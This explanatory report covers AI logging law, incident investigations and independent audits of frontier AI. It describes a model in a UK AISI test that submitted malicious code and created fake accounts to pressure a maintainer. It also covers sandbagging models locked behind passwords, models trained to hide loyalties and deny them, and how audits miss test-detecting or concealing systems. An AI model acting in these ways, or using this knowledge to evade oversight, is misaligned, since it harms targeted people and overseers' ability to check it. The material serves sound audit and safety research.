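Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most hiring tools, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

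Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that period. Six months may be too short for a rejected applicant who learns only later that a program scored their interview. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or an outside copy.

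Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

Rules for vehicles are more specific. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed an event data recorder, which saves details such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a record of when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these entries to tell whether the person or the software was driving.

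### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car's cameras and sensors had recorded the crash, and many Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, staff meant to rely on the video to show what had happened. They played it, or tried to, without mentioning the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

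California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million, accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report. A better recorder would not have helped, because regulators relied on Cruise to select and explain the data. They needed to take possession of the data themselves, as crash investigators do with a flight recorder.

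### The UK institute's investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated one of its own tests in July 2026. It had asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

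UK AISI had transcripts of all 122 runs, so staff could search them for similar conduct. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in total. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

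The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The institute had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran, so the transcripts helped it reconstruct the attack but not prevent it. (Continuous monitoring is a feature of the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits.)

The transcripts also did not show why the model had acted this way. It had written in its reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by restarting the task from a saved point with edited information. Another program imitated the outside world, so nothing reached the real internet.

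The edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even though it generally said that continuing would harm a real person when researchers asked it directly. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. The model's stated belief therefore cannot fully explain what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task.

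That explanation is less certain than the result of the replays. It relies heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The researchers also had no detailed information about the model's training, and the replays were simulations, which models sometimes recognise.

During long tasks, software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The original summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers had to replace before their replays. An audit trail should therefore keep both the full record and the summaries, because the summaries alone would have preserved this error as if it were fact, and without them investigators could not see what the model was reading when it acted.

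Anthropic had made a similar mistake about separate incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises. In July, it described these as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After replays and other tests, it found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

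Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed an incident from January. The company found it in August, after gathering more transcripts for METR's independent investigation. This is modest evidence that companies search more thoroughly when they prepare for an outside investigation. It also matters who sets the investigation's limits. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. But when METR and Redwood Research studied the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

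### Objections to keeping records

Detailed logs can expose private information. The hiring agent's log contains applicants' names and scores, and a chatbot's may contain medical questions. UK AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies. EU rules prevent a car's event recorder from storing information that identifies the vehicle or its owner. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* would keep sensitive content private and place only fingerprints on the blockchain. The company could then delete an old entry's text but keep its fingerprint, and the chain could still be verified. An outsider could guess a short entry by hashing every likely name, so the software should add a random string to each entry before computing the fingerprint.

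Storage costs depend on what the system records. A million 2-kilobyte text entries a day add up to about 370 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Video and sensor data take up far more space, which is one reason to save only the data from around an incident. For text, reading the logs can cost more than storing them. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, it used a simple scan for signs of internet access and had Claude review only the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2%.

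Companies also worry that their logs will reveal trade secrets. Falco and colleagues propose that only independent auditors see the confidential details. This protects a company's designs from competitors but requires the public to trust the auditor.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because a log can become evidence in a lawsuit and a company may prefer not to create it. Aviation partly addresses this by protecting pilots who report near misses. US law also bars parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, though they can still use the underlying facts. Similar protection could cover AI developers who report near misses promptly, but not those who hide them. Logs can also help the company that keeps them. In the hiring example, the employer could use the third entry to show that the database vendor was partly at fault.

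## What does an independent audit check, and how sure can it be?

An independent auditor usually starts with a claim the company has made, for instance that a model is safe enough to use or that staff followed a policy. The auditor gathers evidence and reports whether it supports the claim. How sure the auditor can be depends on what the company hands over and how much of it the auditor can check.

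### One audit from start to finish

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how outsiders checked that conclusion.

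1. *Contract and scope.* METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. From 20 August, a small team could read the draft. Anthropic asked the team to comment publicly on the argument and on the passages it planned to withhold. The report did not deal with human misuse, such as help with biological weapons, so the review didn't either.
2. *Criteria.* METR asked three questions about each major claim: was the information adequate, was the reasoning sound, and did METR agree? It graded problems as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem was one likely to affect the main conclusion.
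3. *Access.* Anthropic shared the full report, a critique by its own staff, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomous Opus 4 was.
4. *Evidence.* METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, because such a model might learn to hide its aims. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been.
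5. *Analysis.* METR worked through nine ways in which sabotage could happen. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might recognise a test, or pursue a bad goal, without writing anything about it. Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour would then prove less than the company thought.
6. *Correction.* Both sides revised their drafts. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one listed 3 and 9, some of them new.
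7. *Conclusion.* METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.
8. *Publication.* Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR confirmed that the public report marked every redaction, and it considered the redactions reasonable. Both documents came out on 28 October.
9. *Follow-up.* METR recommended that Anthropic record incidents more thoroughly and test its monitoring on models known to misbehave. Anthropic also suggested ways to reduce the pressure on future models' reasoning, as METR had advised.

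The follow-up question about training was the most productive step, since it led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. But METR depended on Anthropic to look again and report honestly what it found, and a company that wanted to deceive METR could probably have done so. To check the company's answers for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

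At the correction stage, a company may press for a kinder verdict as well as point out errors. Brundage and colleagues would let the company respond only at set points and would keep its objections on record, so that readers can see how the auditors answered them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

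### Model, application or organisation

METR reviewed an argument about particular models. Other audits examine an application built on a model, or the organisation that runs it. Suppose the employer's interview program uses a general-purpose language model. In a model audit, the auditor might test whether the model rates the same answer lower when the speaker stammers. In an application audit, the auditor would test the whole program as the employer set it up, including the speech recognition, the cut-off score and the recruiter's screen. In a governance audit, the auditor would ask who approved the program, whether that person had read the risk assessment, and who can switch the program off.

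Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models with audits of governance at frontier developers. Model audits give the most direct evidence of what a model can do, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the model's safeguards. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer because committees and approval rules seldom change, but a company can follow its approval rules and still approve a dangerous model.

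Many large companies already have employees who do such work. An internal audit function reports directly to the board, so the managers it audits do not control what the board hears. The chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The auditors can be employees, outside contractors or both. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the checking.

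Internal auditors can work all year and see material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. But they work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to give the public credible assurance on their own.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

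The riskiest model may be one the auditor never saw. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Similarly, an auditor who tested Anthropic's biological classifiers only on its public products in 2025 would not have learned that they were off on the platforms its contractors used.

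The same model can also become riskier after the audit if the company gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or rewrites its standing instructions. The auditor may have tested a configuration that customers never used.

Parts that seem safe separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still answer it in pieces across several. Small error rates also add up. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, independently each time. That might be tolerable if a person reads every answer, but an agent that takes 200 steps unattended would make at least one such mistake in about 87% of its tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

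Finally, a company that protects its product well can still protect its internal systems badly. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

These errors are the main reason Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, including their computing hardware. The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that did not fit either did not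 involve a frontier system or did not cause very significant harm. The researchers deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

Their plan has eight principles:

- *Scope.* Auditors cover all four categories. In each, they verify what the company claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry.
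- *Whole organisation.* A single audit may concentrate on one part, but its report says how that part relates to the rest.
- *Levels of assurance.* Auditors state on a common scale how much confidence their conclusion deserves.
- *Access.* Auditors see non-public systems and documents under suitable protection. If the company refuses without good reason, they count the refusal against it.
- *Continuous monitoring.* Auditors look at governance once or twice a year, at releases and incidents when they happen, and at fast-changing settings all the time, with automated tools.
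- *Independence and expertise.* Auditors have no stake in the result. A lead auditor hires any specialists the work requires and answers for all of it.
- *Rigour.* Auditors choose their own methods. Where possible, they write down what would count as success before they see any results.
- *Clarity.* The report sets out its scope, exclusions, conclusions and reasons. The board receives the full text, and the public gets at least a summary.

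### Four levels of assurance

The common scale is the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives the main features of each level, with the readiness that Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Evidence | Methods | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; selected documents; written statements by the company | The auditor's own tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
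| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to important systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Repeats of some company tests, targeted red-teaming, interviews across departments, some continuous monitoring | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internal workings of all models; detailed logs; any staff member, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
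| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, weights, hardware and physical sites | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor can detect dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, safeguards that fail in basic ways, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor cannot detect abilities that only skilled testers would draw out, staff who ignore the written policy, models the company has not disclosed, or deliberate concealment. The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. Some professions would not call such work an audit, though Brundage and colleagues think it is better than a company's self-assessment.

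An auditor at AAL-2 relies less on the company's statements and can find negligence, selective reporting of good results, and differences between policy and practice. But the auditor still checks only a sample. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and ten of them broke its rules. An auditor who examines 20 at random has about a 34% chance of missing all ten. If the company picks the 20, the auditor may not find any of them.

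The two higher levels are meant to expose deception as well as mistakes. At AAL-3, an auditor could detect most concealment but could still be fooled if someone tampered with the monitoring. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of resources to do so. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even then, a wholly new method of evasion, or chips altered before delivery, could defeat the auditor.

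Neither level was feasible in January 2026. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for all of a company's large-scale computing and confirm that each block did what the company claims. That is technically difficult, and METR's trouble with Anthropic's estimates shows how far auditors were from doing it. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what ran on it, and recording tools that have been formally proved correct. Companies would have to open every system and decision to outsiders for years, which none had agreed to do. The dates in the table assume large investments would begin soon.

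Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as very uncertain.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model "cannot materially help with cyberattacks". An auditor cannot test this claim until someone defines "materially help". The auditor might decide, for example, that the claim fails if the model can complete at least 5% of a set of realistic attack exercises.

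At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks and access to the model with its filters off. The model completes none of 60 private exercises. By the formula for clean tests, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is just under 5%, so the claim holds, but only for exercises like these and with the tools the auditor had. The auditor may not write that the model "cannot" help. Brundage and colleagues suggest the wording "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", with the audit's length and type of access stated beside it.

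At AAL-2, the auditor has four months. The developer's engineers share the tools they use to get the best performance from the model, and the auditor gives the model more time for each exercise. The model now completes 9 of the 60, or 15%, so the developer's claim is false. The auditor then tries the exercises on the product as customers receive it, with the filters on, and all 60 attempts fail. The auditor also confirms from sampled logs that customers have the version it tested, and from decision records that the developer followed its own rules when it released the model.

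The auditor can now report that the model has some ability to carry out attacks, that its filters stopped every attempt in the test, and that the developer followed its release procedure for this version. This is a weaker claim about the model, but what it says about the product is better supported. Readers can also see that the filters need watching, because the product's safety depends on them.

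If the model had failed all 60 exercises again, the auditor could have written that it reproduced the developer's results. It still could not have stated what the model cannot do, because an AAL-2 auditor assumes the developer is not hiding a more capable version.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the High capability threshold. It did this because users can retrain such models to remove their safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the models after release. The retraining was expensive, so OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

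The review took several weeks. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the scope to improvements it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A reviewer who thought the question needed a three-month experiment could not have recommended one. OpenAI changed its retraining process in response to the outside feedback, and its model card for gpt-oss lists which recommendations it adopted and which it did not. After a private review, readers usually cannot see what a company declined to do.

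METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6. METR began the review on 11 February and sent its text to Anthropic for publication review on 4 March. It saw the unredacted report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Some answers reduced its concerns. In another, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught.

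METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements with the supporting argument: the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and METR wants to limit such rights in future to the removal of sensitive information.

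The next review produced the clearest example of an auditor catching an error. Anthropic's February risk report stated that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that this was inaccurate, because five of the 16 had at first given other answers. Anthropic contacted them individually, and one never directly answered the question. The lowest probability staff could choose was "under 50%", so an estimate of 40% would have looked the same as an estimate of zero. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

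METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR's sabotage review had also counted weeks of public use in the model's favour. An auditor deciding before release has no evidence from public use, so these reviews do not show that METR could have reached the same confidence in time to stop a launch.

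METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement did not amount to approval of the whole report. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from these weapons because of the gap in its classifiers.

In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring.

These reviews were closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2 in length and in how much they relied on what the companies supplied. Such reviews are also not yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, as thezvi points out.

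### Auditing without agreed criteria

An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria like these. METR ran into this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Anthropic had never specified how often, or in what way, the model would have to misbehave to prove the claim wrong. Without such criteria, two competent auditors could see the same evidence and disagree, and a company could look for the more lenient one.

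One reply is that auditors can do much of their work without a general standard of safety. METR did not need one to establish that a survey respondent had not answered the question. An auditor can likewise check whether a company ran the tests it described and followed its own release rules. But a company can easily pass such an audit by promising little, or by rewriting a promise it is about to break.

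Auditors can also assemble criteria from laws, international standards and company policies, and ask experts to fill the gaps. For example, according to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, so an auditor would have to look elsewhere for a limit.

More detailed rules would make verdicts more consistent, as Falco and colleagues intended with their pass-or-fail tests. But companies might satisfy the rules without reducing the risk, and the rules would quickly become outdated. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let its methods change. They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach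 similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would show how much a verdict depends on the auditor.

AEF-1, a first standard for frontier AI evaluations, covers how evaluators work, including their independence and what they disclose about limits on their access and on publication. An evaluator could comply with all of it and still have no agreed threshold for unacceptable risk.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to engage external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so some auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

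## How much access do auditors need?

A company that hires an auditor decides what the auditor may see. It can let the auditor use the model through a chat window, hand over the model, or let the auditor read internal records and question staff. The table shows what each arrangement would allow an auditor to do when examining the employer's interview program, assuming the program uses a general-purpose language model.

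| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim the auditor can test | A claim the auditor cannot test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Questions and answers only | These 500 answers get the same scores with and without a stammer | No group of applicants gets unfair scores |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the model's written reasoning, the probability of each possible next word, or the option to switch off safeguards | The model refuses to guess an applicant's ethnicity even with its filters off | The written reasoning shows how the model really reached a score |
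| White-box | Weights and internal states, usually with permission to retrain the model | A little retraining does not bring back behaviour the developer tried to remove | The employer uses this version of the model |
| Documents and staff | Training data, test reports, decision records, interviews | The employer assessed the risks before it bought the program | The program behaves as the documents describe |

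Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts reading the model's reasoning and switching off filters as black-box access, because the auditor still sees only inputs and outputs. Since the label alone is ambiguous, an audit report should list what the auditor was able to do.

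### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box audits can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. An auditor can send only a limited number of inputs and has to guess which ones matter. This works for something people already think to test, such as a stammer, but works badly for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, because the auditor would have to find the trigger by chance. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

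With white-box access, an auditor can replace some of this guessing with calculation. They can use the weights to compute which small change to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make that change and repeat. Many black-box attacks are slower versions of the same method. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then trying them on the closed models.

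An auditor can also look for information inside the model. Suppose the worry is that a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only compare many conversations. A white-box auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal states. If the classifier cannot do it, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics at all, which is better evidence than any number of even-handed answers. (The classifier might just be a poor one, so this isn't proof either.)

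Black-box audits have nevertheless produced some of the field's best-known results. For Gender Shades, the researchers ran 1,270 photographs through three companies' facial analysis products and compared the answers with the correct labels. Without access to the weights, they showed that one product misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the results describe how the system really behaves and that the method works regardless of the system's internal design. Black-box access may be enough for an auditor to show that a hiring tool discriminates. Casper and colleagues' argument applies mainly to claims that a system is safe.

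### Newer evidence

One assumption of the 2024 argument was that tools for reading a model's internals would keep improving. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how useful several of these tools are in *AuditBench*. They varied the training of an open model with 70 billion parameters to produce 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

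The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary chat. Its best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. White-box tools did worse. They raised the average from 40% to 47% on one group of easier models, but on harder ones they often made no difference or made results worse, partly because the agent couldn't tell useful signals from noise.

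This weakens the case for white-box access less than it seems to. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human expert might have learned more from the same signals. The tool that worked best bypassed the chat format, which is impossible in an ordinary chat window, so an auditor of a closed model would still need the developer's help. The agent also could not retrain the target model, which mattered most in another experiment.

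Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide what they can do, or "sandbag". One team prepared five models, two of them trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two. It could question the models and examine their internal states, but it couldn't retrain them. It correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly labelled all three ordinary models as sandbagging.

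The black-box checks failed because the first team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model's answers. Classifiers that read the models' internal states did better, but they raised false alarms over odd habits the first team had added, such as double negatives. In a second round, the auditors could retrain the models. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

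By retraining a model, the auditors could thus learn how capable it was, but not whether anyone had hidden that capability. Knowing the capability may be enough to decide whether to release a model. The result comes from a single game with models built on one open model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

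Few outside auditors get this kind of access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Extra access is also of little use without time to build tests for it. Evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

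Developers have sometimes shared more. Anthropic let government testers in the United States and Britain examine several versions of its classifiers, and says their findings helped it strengthen the classifiers. Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers can already provide grey-box access, including fine-tuning and word probabilities.

### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving auditors access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and an auditor who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

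Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them. The four main ways of protecting the secrets of one or both sides are at very different stages of development.

Auditors can work on the developer's premises, using its machines, so that the model's weights never leave. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the initial data was too limited. Auditors can examine a model of any size this way, but the developer can watch what they do.

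**Redacted or indirect sharing.** METR read Anthropic's reports in full, while the public got redacted versions. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, showed that software can let outsiders run their own checks on a language model's unpublished training data without seeing the data.

A **secure enclave** is a sealed part of a chip that processes data while keeping it hidden, even from the computer's owner. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted questions. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, a step called attestation. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed software before releasing its decryption keys. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

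In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute tried this with GPT-2, an old open model with at most 1.5 billion parameters. By August 2026, Google DeepMind had let two outside groups, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, test its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The model is one of Google's lighter ones, though the company has not published its size. The evaluators could send prompts and read responses, which Google never saw, but they had no access to the weights.

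*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a deeper trial on a larger model. The tests read the internal states of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave. The enclave made the work about a third slower, mostly because the inspection tool makes the processor and the graphics chips exchange many more encrypted messages. Without the tool, the slowdown was about 7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the trial. Still, the figures suggest that the slowdown is no longer a good reason to refuse white-box access.

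Security may still be an obstacle to deeper access. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several known kinds of attack on enclaves. Auditors might also reconstruct parts of a model from the internal states they receive, so *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an extra layer that controls what may leave the enclave. None of these trials gave outsiders access to the internals of a closed frontier model.

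**Zero-knowledge proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. A developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer the model gives, the developer supplies a proof that those weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without trusting the developer or its chips. However, the proofs are slow to generate. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of GLM-5.1's size. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Each proof also covers only a specific statement, so the method is poorly suited to an auditor who wants to explore without a particular question in mind.

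### The RUSI framework

A developer that wants to give outsiders access to its models still has to decide which safeguards each kind of access requires. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a task force on this question with Google's support. The task force's report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and exchanges with 39 experts. It covers closed models and private evaluators, but not government regulators.

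Hurel and colleagues start from a deadlock. Developers restrict access because they fear leaks, evaluators then lack the information they need, and nobody has mapped which access creates which danger. Their answer is a matrix that sets kinds of access against seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
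- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that stays open after the audit ends

They rate a combination "high" if an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" if the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" if it helps little.

Deeper access is rated riskier for some threats but not for others. Reading a model's weights carries a high risk of theft, while asking it questions carries a medium one, because a competitor can train a copy on the answers. The risk of jailbreaks, however, is high for asking questions and medium for reading the internals. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous overall, which is a problem for auditors because retraining also worked best against sandbagging.

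The report pairs each risk with controls. For example, it suggests guarding against theft with enclaves, session logs and a contractual duty to destroy data afterwards. Accounts should expire automatically. The report recommends that developers and evaluators adopt common terms, including the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues, and match access to the purpose of each test. They should also agree on how to grant, monitor and revoke access, and share information about security incidents so that they can replace the initial ratings with ones based on evidence.

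Those ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of the report's examples, such as the suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, did not involve auditors. Hurel and colleagues also decline to define "sufficient access". Their matrix rates the risks of granting access but does not estimate what an auditor would miss if the developer refused, so a cautious company could use it to justify refusing.

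### Is the audited system the one in use?

Even an auditor with access to a model's weights may not be examining the system that people actually use. The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015, US regulators announced that the cars contained software that detected official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on full emission controls only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars.

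An AI developer could do something similar by giving the auditor's account a safer version or stricter filters, or by training a model to act differently when it recognises a test. It could also mislead an auditor unintentionally, because models often change in the weeks before release. In April 2025, Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a popular public ranking but released a different version for download.

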